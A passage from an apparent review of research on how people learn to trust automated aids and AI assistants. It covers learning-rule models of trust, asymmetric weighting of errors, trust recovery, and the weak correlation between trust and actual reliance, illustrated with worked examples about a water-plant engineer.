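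Hutchinson and colleagues also recorded whether participants accepted the advice. Participants accepted it more when they rated the aid's reliability above their own, much as the trust-minus-self-confidence rule predicts. But after a period of low accuracy, their beliefs about the aid and their acceptance of its advice diverged, so measuring only one would have given a wrong estimate of the other.

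### Learning at two speeds

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed all three experiments to find which learning rule best described the estimates. They used data from 240 of the 260 participants, excluding those who seemed not to be engaging with the question. They fitted seven learning rules to each participant's series of estimates, along with a "no updating" rule under which the participant gives the same estimate throughout, apart from random variation. They compared the rules using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

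A two-speed version of the delta rule had the best overall score in seven of the eight conditions. It came second in the eighth, but ranked first when Strickland and colleagues excluded one participant who had responded unusually. The counting rule generally ranked low because it cannot produce a recency effect.

Under the two-speed rule, an operator keeps two estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. She normally reports the slow estimate. If the two differ by more than some threshold, she takes this as a sign that the assistant has changed and reports the fast estimate.

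Suppose the engineer's slow rate is 0.03, her fast rate is 0.35 and her threshold is 30 points, all typical of the fitted values. She starts at 80% and sees the same eight outcomes as in the table above. After five right recommendations, her slow estimate is 83% and her fast estimate is 98%, so she reports 83%. After the first error, the estimates are 80% and 63%, still less than 30 points apart, so she reports 80%. After the second, they are 78% and 41%, so she switches to the fast estimate and reports 41%. After the third, she reports 27%. If the ninth recommendation is right, her fast estimate rises to 52%, which is within 30 points of the slow one, so she goes back to the slow estimate and reports 76%, almost 50 points more than she reported one recommendation earlier.

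The ordinary delta rule, which has a single learning rate, could not reproduce both people's strong reactions to the latest outcome and their slower changes over dozens of decisions. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the rule, it underestimated the reactions to the latest outcome. It no longer fitted the slower changes when they raised the learning rate to match those reactions.

The table gives the average fitted rates for each condition. The last two columns are shares of the participants whom Strickland and colleagues could clearly assign to one rule.

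| Condition | Aid's accuracy over time | Slow rate | Fast rate | Two-speed rule fits best | No updating fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High start | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 42% | 21% |
| Low start | 60% for 40, then 75% for 80 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 37% | 30% |
| Alternating, high first | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% for 40 each | 0.03 | 0.35 | 37% | 7% |
| Alternating, low first | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% for 40 each | 0.01 | 0.44 | 22% | 17% |
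| Constant | 75% for 160 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 26% | 13% |
| Large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 17% | 4% |
| Medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 48% | 26% |
| Small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21% | 47% |

The slow rates are low enough to explain much of the lag. At a rate of 0.03, an operator closes about 70% of the gap between her estimate and the truth over 40 outcomes. If the aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 55%, her slow estimate is still about 67% when the next change comes. At 0.01, she closes only a third of the gap. A fast estimate, with a rate of 0.35, is about as noisy as an average of the last five outcomes, so it picks up a real decline within a few decisions but also reacts to chance runs of errors.

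A good fit shows only that people's answers look like those of someone who keeps two running estimates in their head. Strickland and colleagues note that a model in which people instead recall a few past outcomes, usually recent ones, predicts much the same average behaviour.

### Differences between participants

The two-speed rule fit the group best. Strickland and colleagues could clearly assign 83% of participants to a single rule, but the two-speed rule was not the best fit for most of these participants in any condition. Depending on the condition, the counting rule fit 0% to 9% of them best, and the no-updating rule fit 4% to 47% best (the paper's text gives 7% rather than 4%). The two-speed and ordinary delta rules together accounted for 26% to 61%.

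Others changed their estimates in steps. Under the rule that fitted them best, a person keeps one estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then makes a new one from the outcomes since the apparent change. This rule was the best fit for 37% of the assigned participants in one of the alternating conditions, the same share as the two-speed rule. These people reacted little to the latest outcome but followed the longer changes.

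The no-updating group was largest in the condition where there was least to learn. Those participants were told in the instructions that the aid had been 90% accurate, and it was, except during 40 decisions when its accuracy fell to 70%. Someone who answered 90% every time would have been right for three quarters of the experiment and 20 points too high for the rest. In the condition where accuracy fell to 30%, almost everyone's estimates changed. This suggests that some people update only when the evidence is hard to ignore, but each condition had only about 25 clearly assigned participants, so 4% is a single person.

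Low effort could also explain some of the flat estimates. The participants were students working for course credit, and Strickland and colleagues accept that some may not have tried to learn how reliable the aid was.

### One assistant, three tasks

The aid in the ship experiments did only one job. Many people now use a single AI system for several, and it may do some much better than others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people learn about such a system. They recruited 240 American adults online, and each made ten decisions in each of three tasks: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures.

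The assistant was simulated, using answers the experimenters had written in advance. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each decision, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had not used it, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The task order varied so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

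Biswas and colleagues used the counting rule as their standard for how much people should learn from each outcome. To measure how firmly each participant held their first estimate, they asked before each task what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. For example, a participant who starts at 70% might say she would move to 75% after a right answer and 58% after a wrong one. Her answers match a counting rule with p = 3.5 and q = 1.5, a fairly weak prior belief. They could then use the rule to calculate how far she should move after each real outcome.

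Participants' beliefs moved in the direction the rule predicted, but only about half as far. The estimated slope was 0.52, where 1 would mean full agreement with the rule. If the engineer's counting rule gave a rise of 5 points, she would typically report about 2.6.

This standard depends on people's own hypothetical answers, so "half the Bayesian rate" partly means that people moved less than they had implied they would. Many of those answers were incoherent. Some participants said, for instance, that a right answer would lower their opinion of the AI. The strictest analysis could therefore use only 3,430 changes in belief, but the slope stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules for handling the incoherent answers.

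### Beliefs that carry over

Participants carried some of their belief about the assistant into the next task. A participant whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher, according to the main model, or about 4 according to a simpler one. By analogy, if one engineer finishes a month of fault diagnosis thinking the assistant is 90% reliable and another finishes at 60%, the first will expect it to be about 9 to 13 points more accurate than the second will when they start using it to order spare parts.

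Some of this could reflect people's general habits, since an optimist might give high estimates for every task. Biswas and colleagues found that each additional point on a five-point scale of inclination to trust automation went with an opening estimate about 8 points higher. But the assistant's accuracy in one task also predicted people's opening estimates in the next, and general optimism cannot explain that, because the experimenters set the accuracy. This effect disappeared when the statistical model included people's beliefs at the end of the earlier task, so the assistant's performance seems to have affected the next opening estimate only through the impression it left.

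Biswas and colleagues treat carry-over as irrational because they assume that a rational person would reset her beliefs for an unrelated task, which is debatable. The same assistant did all three tasks, and a newcomer cannot know how closely its skills are related. If it has just failed seven out of ten grammar questions, she might reasonably expect less of its travel plans. But it counts against participants that they could not have known whether carrying over 3 points in 10 was too much or too little.

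People did distinguish between the tasks to some extent. Relative to their belief at the end of the previous task, they started about 7 points higher on travel and 9 points higher on pictures than on grammar. This partly supports the prediction that operators trust an assistant more for the functions it performs well, but they were relying on expectations because they had not yet seen it attempt the new task.

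### From belief to delegation

The experiment also shows how belief relates to action, because participants chose on every decision whether to hand it to the AI. Biswas and colleagues used each person's latest reported belief in the AI and self-confidence to predict the next choice. Holding the other factor constant, higher belief in the AI made people more likely to delegate, and higher self-confidence made them less likely to.

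In the model, belief in the AI has a coefficient of 1.92 and self-confidence has a coefficient of −1.54, both on scales from 0 to 1. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, a 0.1 increase in belief raises that chance to about 55%, and a 0.1 increase in self-confidence lowers it to about 46%. The coefficients are similar in size, as we would expect if people compare their trust in the AI with their self-confidence.

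Belief still fell far short of determining whether people delegated. By the same calculation, raising someone's belief from 50% to 90% would increase their probability of delegating only from 50% to 68%. These figures are averages over many people, so they don't show whether each person becomes gradually more likely to delegate as belief rises or switches abruptly at a point that varies from person to person. Belief mattered most in the grammar task and least in the picture task, where participants already delegated often.

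### Reports that did not move

Few participants' reported beliefs moved about half as far as they should have each time, even though a slope of one half suggests that pattern. Later the same year, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reported changes in belief were exactly zero and another 9% were smaller than 5 points.

Leaving out the unchanged reports made the average slope much steeper:

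| Changes in belief included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All | 0.494 |
| Leaving out task records that a no-updating rule fitted best | 0.682 |
| Only task records with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 |

When people changed their reports, they changed them by about as much as the counting rule predicted. The average combined many reports that did not change with fewer that changed a lot. People were more likely to change their reports after a more surprising outcome. For example, a participant who thought the AI was 90% reliable was more likely to change her answer after an error than after another success.

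Rounding can hide learning in some reports and exaggerate it in others, so the data do not show that people learned nothing two thirds of the time or that they learned almost perfectly the rest of the time. Suppose the engineer's private estimate starts at 80% and drops by 2 points after each of three errors, and she always reports it to the nearest 10%. Her private estimates are 78%, 76% and 74%, but she reports 80%, 80% and 70%. Her reported changes are therefore zero, zero and 10 points. An analyst would count two failures to learn and one overreaction, although she learned the same amount every time.

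Biswas and colleagues cannot rule out several explanations for the unchanged reports, including rounding. Participants might also have grown tired of answering the same question, or thought a small change not worth reporting. About 37% of reports changed after each of the first three outcomes in a task, compared with about 29% to 33% after later ones. This decline could reflect fatigue or participants settling into the task, but their beliefs were also developing over those decisions, so it has no single clear cause.

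The researchers calculated the slope of 0.949 only from reports that had changed, which leaves out the occasions when someone's belief moved too little to change their report. As in the rounding example, the remaining changes can look larger than the learning behind them. Biswas and colleagues therefore describe the slope as a way of breaking down the average, not as an estimate of how fast people learn.

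Some participants never changed their reported estimates of the AI's accuracy in any of the 30 decisions. At the start of a task, their estimates were about 30 points away from its actual accuracy, much like everyone else's. At the end they were still about 30 points away, while the other participants' error had fallen to 21. Accurate first estimates are therefore unlikely to explain why these participants made no changes. They either did not learn or did not report what they had learned.

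Even an error of 21 points is large after ten clear outcomes. The assistant's accuracy over each set of ten was exactly 30%, 60% or 90%, so anyone who tallied the answers and ignored their first impression would have had no error at the end. Someone who gave that impression as much weight as the ten outcomes would have been off by about 15 points.

### How recency and slow updating can both hold

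Participants in the ship experiments reacted strongly to the latest outcome, while participants in the three-task experiment changed their beliefs too little on average. These results seem to conflict partly because the researchers compared people with the counting rule at different points in a record.

Suppose an engineer uses a plain delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, and we compare her with a counting rule that starts with a prior worth five outcomes. Over the first ten outcomes, the counting rule's learning rate falls from 0.17 to 0.07, averaging about 0.10. Her belief moves about half as far as it would under the counting rule, so she looks too cautious. At the fifteenth outcome, the two rates are equal. By the 160th, the counting rule's rate is 0.006, and her belief moves about eight times as far as it would under that rule. She now appears to put too much weight on recent events,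 although she has not changed how she learns. Participants in the three-task experiment saw ten outcomes per task, and those in the ship experiments saw 120 or 160.

Task length cannot explain everything, because in the ship experiments some people's estimates changed a lot after a single error. The way people gave their answers may have contributed. Hutchinson and colleagues reset the slider to 50% before each estimate, so participants had to choose a position every time, and even someone who meant to repeat an answer could land a few points away. In an older probability-learning experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, the slider stayed where the participant had last set it. People mostly left it alone and made occasional large changes. Later researchers argued that the design had discouraged small adjustments. Resetting the slider may also distort estimates, by drawing them towards 50%.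 Strickland and colleagues allowed for distortions of this general kind in a further analysis and still found that the two-speed rule fitted best.

Averaging over people can also hide strong reactions. If half the engineers in a plant never change their estimates and the other half change theirs by exactly the amount the counting rule gives, the average slope is 0.5, even though no individual engineer has a slope of 0.5. Both datasets contain this kind of mixture. In the three-task experiment, a no-updating rule best described 35.5% of the task records that Biswas and colleagues classified. That share is within the range that Strickland and colleagues found across their conditions.

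However, ten outcomes are too few to say much about any one person. Biswas and colleagues tested their method by simulating records from known rules and checking whether it identified the right one. It identified the no-updating rule 60% of the time, but most of the gradual-learning rules less than 20% of the time. It did somewhat better, at 40%, on a rule with different learning rates for right and wrong answers, which neither the counting rule nor the delta rule allows.

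The unchanged reports make adherence harder to predict. An engineer might report the same belief, "80%", after each of three errors but start overriding the assistant after the second. Her reports would then predict her behaviour poorly, even if her private belief had followed the record closely. In the three-task experiment, reports changed about as often when people had delegated (30% of the time) as when they had answered themselves (33%). But Biswas and colleagues did not model belief, reporting and delegation together, so their data cannot show how often people changed their behaviour while their reports stayed the same.

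## Do an assistant's errors count for more than its successes?

Under both the counting rule and the delta rule, a right recommendation and a wrong one are equally strong evidence. An operator might instead give errors more weight. She might also react more to early errors, or to errors she would never have made herself. Two assistants that are each right 80% of the time could then earn different levels of trust, and an operator could keep trusting a good assistant too little no matter how long its record became.

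### Why a bigger drop need not mean a bigger weight

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid that helped them identify and manage faults. Its failures affected their trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

Someone who weights successes and failures equally would often show the same pattern. Suppose the engineer in the water plant uses the counting rule and has counted nine successes and one failure, so she estimates that the assistant is right 90% of the time. Another success raises her estimate to 91%, while a failure lowers it to 82%. The failure moves her estimate nine times as far because it is further from what she expected. If her estimate were 50%, the two outcomes would move it equally, and below 50% a success would move it more. To show that errors carry extra weight, researchers need to fit a rule that allows unequal weights, or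 look at where trust settles after a long record.

### A rule with two weights

Guo and Yang built such a rule. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), each success adds a weight a to one side of the operator's tally and each failure adds a weight b to the other. If her starting expectation is worth p successes and q failures, then after c right recommendations and f wrong ones

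trust = (p + ac) ÷ (p + q + ac + bf)

When a and b both equal 1, this is the counting rule. A bandit model of how people depart from recommendations uses the same rule.

As the record grows, the starting expectation matters less and less. If the assistant's accuracy is r, then c is about r times the number of recommendations and f is about (1 − r) times that number. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the number of recommendations leaves

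long-run trust = ar ÷ (ar + b(1 − r))

Trust therefore settles at the assistant's true accuracy only if a equals b. Guo and Yang illustrate their rule with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which give these results:

| Assistant's accuracy | Long-run trust | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.6% | 21.4 points |
| 60% | 37.5% | 22.5 points |
| 70% | 48.3% | 21.7 points |
| 80% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
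| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 99% | 97.5% | 1.5 points |

More evidence does not reduce these shortfalls. After thousands of outcomes, an engineer with these weights would be very sure that an assistant with 80% accuracy deserves trust of about 62%. If she is right 70% of the time and follows the assistant only when she rates it above herself, she will never follow it, even though it is more accurate than she is. Its accuracy would have to be above about 85% for her to start following it.

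She still trusts good assistants more than bad ones. Her trust is 30 points higher for an assistant with 90% accuracy than for one with 70%, which is more than the real difference of 20 points. In Lee and See's terms, her calibration is poor but her resolution is not. An experiment that only compared her trust in the two assistants would not detect the poor calibration.

### Fitting the rule to people who worked with drones

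Guo and Yang tested the rule on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images, and they could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable signalled whether there was danger. Participants rated their trust in it after every trial.

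For most participants, the fitted weight of a failure was larger than that of a success. The model also allowed the opposite result, so this is evidence that trust ratings reacted more to errors than equal weighting would predict. It is weaker evidence that people overestimated how often the detector failed. Someone could know that a detector is right 90% of the time and still rate her trust in it at 78 out of 100, because to her a rating of 90 means something stronger than 90% accuracy. The fitted weights would look the same whether she used the scale this way or overestimated the failure rate.

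The model predicted participants' trust ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, both adapted to use only the detector's performance. Besides the detector's record, the model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its error fell to 0.059 when it used every second rating and rose to 0.085 when it used only one in 25. Most people's trust stabilized as the trials went on, so many models would have predicted the next rating well from a recent one. Guo and Yang did not compare their rule with a version that weights successes and errors equally, which would have shown how much the separate weights improve the predictions.

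Participants were sorted into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust with the detector's performance and then settled. "Oscillators" fluctuated widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout, including four people whose ratings were almost always close to zero. One of the two measures used for sorting was how badly the model predicted each person's trust, so the first type consists largely of people whom the model fits. The disbelievers are harder to attribute to the sorting method, because their trust stayed low even as they watched up to 100 outcomes from a mostly reliable detector.

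### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known evidence that people punish machines for errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title refers to people's preference for a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In the first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Before the paid part, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

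In all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In one of these studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so they were not simply protecting their own judgment. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform saw the model do better. In most of the studies, even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform.

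It was reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the model. The experimenters had described it as sophisticated, and it then missed most of the time. A forecast earned a bonus if it came within five percentiles of the student's true rank. Judging by average earnings, the model did this about 18% of the time and participants about 14%. The participants' mistake was to keep the same opinion of themselves. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen nothing and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own larger errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.7 to 2.5, a difference that could have been due to chance.

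Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans. Their data also suggest that people are especially lenient towards themselves. In the study where the human forecaster was somebody else, seeing that person's errors significantly reduced participants' confidence in the person. Participants who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human, so a rule that compares trust with self-confidence may need to be weighted towards the person.

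Each participant made a single choice that covered all the paid forecasts, and got no feedback afterwards. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people would have returned to the model after seeing it do well, or how often they would have followed it if they had chosen case by case. Everyone who saw the model perform also saw it make errors, so it is hard to separate the effect of those errors from the effect of replacing a flattering description with real results.

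Later findings set limits on algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This need not contradict the earlier result, because participants in the forecasting studies who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An operator who can override individual recommendations has more control than those participants had, so she may be less inclined to abandon the assistant.

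Repeated use can even raise trust in an imperfect system. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. When the AI was highly accurate, their reliance on it did not decline over the 20 cases and their stated trust rose.

### Obvious errors and confident errors

Suppose two assistants are equally accurate, but one misses faults that are hard for anyone to detect and the other misses a pump that is audibly grinding. People trust the second one less. In two target-detection experiments, participants used an aid that missed either easy or difficult targets. When it missed easy ones, they distrusted it more and disagreed with it more often, even on difficult targets. An engineer who sees the assistant miss the grinding pump may therefore start to ignore it on the pumps where she most needs help.

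Whether her inference is sensible depends on the machine. A colleague who missed the grinding pump would probably miss subtler faults too. Different cases may be hard for an AI system, so its failure on a case she finds easy is weaker evidence of how it will do on one she finds difficult.

An AI's stated confidence also affects how much an error lowers trust. In a betting game described in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, a few wrong answers with misleading confidence estimates damaged people's trust, which then recovered very slowly. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted separate learning rates for right and wrong answers from AI systems that stated their confidence in different ways. When the AI was overconfident, people's baseline trust had a learning rate of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. In a condition where successes were more informative, the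 rate was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. The two rates were closer to each other in the other two conditions.

If we put such rates into a plain delta rule, an operator's estimate settles, on average, at a level given by the same formula as Guo and Yang's long-run trust, with the two learning rates in place of the two weights. For an assistant with 80% accuracy, the rates for the overconfident AI give about 72%, and the reversed rates give about 94%. The fitted model was more complicated, because people also learned how far to rely on the AI's stated confidence. But the calculation shows that unequal weighting can produce lasting over-trust as well as lasting distrust. If people give more weight to whichever outcome is more informative, no single ratio of weights will describe an operator across different assistants.

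### Early errors and late errors

Guo and Yang's rule, like the counting rule, ignores the order of outcomes, so an early error and a late one leave the same trust at the end. But the early error causes a larger immediate drop. Suppose an engineer starts with p = 4 and q = 1, and gives each failure 2.5 times the weight of a success. If the assistant's first recommendation is wrong, her trust falls from 80% to 53%, and 20 right recommendations then raise it to 87%. If the error comes after the 20 right recommendations, her trust falls from 96% to the same 87%.

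Under a delta rule, by contrast, the late error would lower her trust slightly more at the time, and she would end the session trusting the assistant less.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Early and late errors both reduced stated trust, but late errors reduced it less, which is closer to what Guo and Yang's rule predicts. Only early errors significantly reduced how much people relied on the advice. A project summary from Indiana University, *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, likewise reports that people are more likely to lose trust after early errors and tend to forgive later ones.

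An experiment summarised by the Berlin University Alliance had the opposite result. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the weight they gave to its advice did not differ. The timing of the ratings could explain some of the disagreement. If participants rated the AI only at the end of a session, a late error would still be fresh, while trust would have partly recovered from an early one. Ratings after every case would record the full drop each time. In both experiments, late errors affected what people said about the AI more than how they used its advice.

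An early success can have lasting effects too. The doctoral dissertation *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. The dissertation found that some first experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. People also grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became familiar with it. According to the dissertation, this tolerance may not always be appropriate. A tolerant operator will be slower to notice that an assistant has started to deteriorate.

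### How quickly trust recovers

Guo and Yang's rule also determines how long recovery takes. To return to a trust level t after one error, an operator needs to see

(b ÷ a) × t ÷ (1 − t)

successes. With equal weights, an engineer at 90% needs nine right recommendations to make up for one wrong one. If a failure counts for 2.5 successes, she needs 23.

People sometimes recover much faster than this. In the experiment with 14 legal cases, Kahr and colleagues found that trust returned rapidly after both early and late errors, and reliance also recovered. In a driving simulator, 16 people rated their trust in an automated car on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. Their average rating fell from 5.7 to 5.1 when the car malfunctioned and returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. Even with equal weights, the formula would require three or four successes for that recovery. Fast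 recovery better fits the two-speed rule that Strickland and colleagues found in the ship experiments, in which a person's estimate can jump back to its old level once recent outcomes look normal.

The malfunction in the simulator was harmless, because the car stopped safely at the roadside. An error that caused damage, such as a flooded basement, would presumably lower trust for longer. When a second group of participants learned beforehand why such malfunctions happen and what the car would do, their trust barely fell, from 5.8 to 5.7.

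Trust recovered more slowly in other experiments. After a language model answered trivia questions incorrectly, people's trust in it recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were. An operator could therefore believe an assistant is as reliable as it was before an error but still trust it less, and perhaps be less willing to follow its advice. Pareek (2024) points out that better accuracy often fails to restore trust fully, and can help only if people can notice it. Someone who relies on an assistant because she lacks the expertise to judge its answers may not be able to notice the improvement.

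Explanations can help restore trust after a failure, depending on its cause. Kox (2025) ran a simulated military mission in which a partner led the way and failed to warn participants of a hazard. Some partners explained that they had missed the threat, and others that they had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting a mistake restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in its ability. The results were the same whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human, which counts against the idea that people always judge machines more harshly.

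### Errors that barely register

An error lowers trust only if the operator notices it and attributes it to the assistant. *CRiDiT* reports a trial of its trust-tracking system with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden experimenter made some of the chatbot's answers worse. In 16 of 25 such cases, the system's estimate of the person's trust did not change. Across six cases among people without financial expertise, the estimate rose by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

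These figures are weak evidence of how people weigh errors they have seen. The system based its estimate mainly on whether participants accepted each answer and only slightly on their ratings, so a person's doubt might barely change the estimate if they still accepted the answer. The experimenter also decided what counted as a worse answer, and participants may have missed the flaw or thought it unimportant. The trial tested the software, and its designers do not claim it shows what causes trust to change. But it is a useful warning about experiments that display the correct answer after every decision, since they make every error obvious.

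People's estimated trust in the chatbot rose after five of nine corrections to its answers and fell after three, perhaps because some corrections revealed flaws that the person had not noticed.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI gains trust by correcting someone else's mistakes. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice an invalid course choice. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, or an AI caught it, either automatically or at the adviser's request. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

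The adviser's mistake lowered students' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use it again, even though the mistake had done no harm. Students trusted the AI about as much when it had just corrected an error as when there had been no error to correct. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a visible success can count for little, but only about 109 people rated the AI, each after a single session, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The AI was also right every time, so Kim and colleagues could not compare any trust it gained by correcting an error with the trust it would have lost by making one.

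## Do operators follow advice in proportion to their trust?

Trust can predict adherence only if operators act on it. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people delegated more to the AI when they believed it was more reliable, but this belief left much of their behaviour unexplained. Other experiments with alarms, process controllers and decision aids have measured both trust and behaviour, and show how closely the two are usually related.

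### Trusting people are not always heavy users

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews the correlations these experimenters reported between trust and "dependence", which covers both carrying out a system's recommendations and using automation more generally. The correlation was low on average, so people who trusted an automated system more did not necessarily use it more.

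Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, contains an earlier version of the review that lists 25 correlations between trust and use. Their weighted average was 0.15, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that average gives the share of the variation in use that trust accounted for, which was only about 2%. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight were negative.

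Some of these figures deserve little weight. Muir and Moray's process-control work produced correlations of 0.71, the highest in the set, and −0.16, each from only six people. Several experiments contributed more than one correlation from the same participants. The average also combines different behaviours, such as answering alarms and switching on a controller. Imprecise questionnaires would make the relationship look weaker than it is, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Even if measurement error had reduced the correlation by a quarter, the true value would be only 0.20.

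Among 18 people in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, the correlations between trust and use were slightly negative, from −0.23 to −0.17. Yet Lee's model of operators' trust and self-confidence over time accounted for most of the variation in how much they used the same kind of controllers. These results are compatible because an operator may use a controller more on days when she trusts it more, but still use it less than a colleague who trusts it less.

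Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. The average correlation was −0.31, so people who trusted a system more tended to look at it less. But this average is based on only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from a group of six people.

### How trust and use can rise together

In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, though the exact ratio depends on how researchers put a rating and a behaviour on a common scale. Both increases are in the direction that the calibrated-trust account predicts.

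Trust and use can both change with reliability even if the most trusting people are not the heaviest users. Suppose four engineers in the water plant work first with a version of the assistant that is 70% accurate, then with one that is 90% accurate, and rate their trust in each out of 100.

| Engineer | Trust, 70% version | Adherence, 70% version | Trust, 90% version | Adherence, 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
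| A | 40 | 70% | 60 | 80% |
| B | 50 | 50% | 70 | 60% |
| C | 60 | 80% | 80 | 90% |
| D | 70 | 60% | 90 | 70% |
| Average | 55 | 65% | 75 | 75% |

Every engineer's trust rises by 20 points and her adherence by 10. But within each version, the correlation between trust and adherence across the four engineers is exactly zero. D trusts the assistant most but follows it less than A, who trusts it least. D might be more confident in her own judgment, while A might have too many pumps to think about each one.

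The prediction is that each person's adherence moves with their own trust, and this holds for all four engineers. The low correlation across people therefore doesn't refute it. But the low correlation does mean that a manager couldn't predict how often an engineer would follow the assistant from her trust rating alone. The manager would also need to know how often she had followed it before.

Trust and the rate at which operators follow advice can also rise together without trust causing the change in behaviour. An engineer who checks every recommendation will carry out more of them when more of them are right, however much she trusts the assistant. In three studies that Patton's dissertation cites, trust statistically explained part of the effect of reliability on use. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), another dissertation, argues that trust explains why false alarms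 make people respond to fewer alarms. Such analyses are consistent with trust affecting behaviour, but if researchers only measure trust and don't vary it separately, something else that changes along with it could be responsible.

### Military pilots and optional automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link with 17 US Army aviators at the Army's aeromedical research laboratory. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped too far. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

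Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general inclination to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this system. Neither score predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts. They also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90%.

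How often the 17 aviators switched on automation unprompted varied widely by task. Across their 68 trials, they did so in 59 for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Workload predicted whether they followed prompts, with an average rating of 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not.

The study was too small to rule out a weak relationship between trust and use. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 would require roughly 350 people. The aviators also may not have noticed the change in reliability. The experimenters produced it by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how far performance could drift, which is less obvious than a visibly wrong answer. The results for workload and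 task type are more informative because those effects were large enough to detect even in a small sample.

### Why one level of trust cannot predict two behaviours

The water plant's assistant recommends either stopping a pump or leaving it running, and an operator may have good reason to treat these recommendations differently. Alarm researchers call following the first *compliance* and following the second *reliance* in the narrow sense. An operator with high narrow reliance also doesn't keep checking a pump that the assistant recommends leaving alone.

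Suppose two assistants each assess 1,000 vibration readings, of which 200 come from faulty pumps. Both are right 90% of the time, but one's errors are all false alarms and the other's are all misses.

| | False-alarm-prone assistant | Miss-prone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0 |
| Faults missed | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy pumps correctly left running | 700 | 800 |
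| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| "Stop" recommendations that are right | 67% | 100% |
| "Leave running" recommendations that are right | 100% | 89% |

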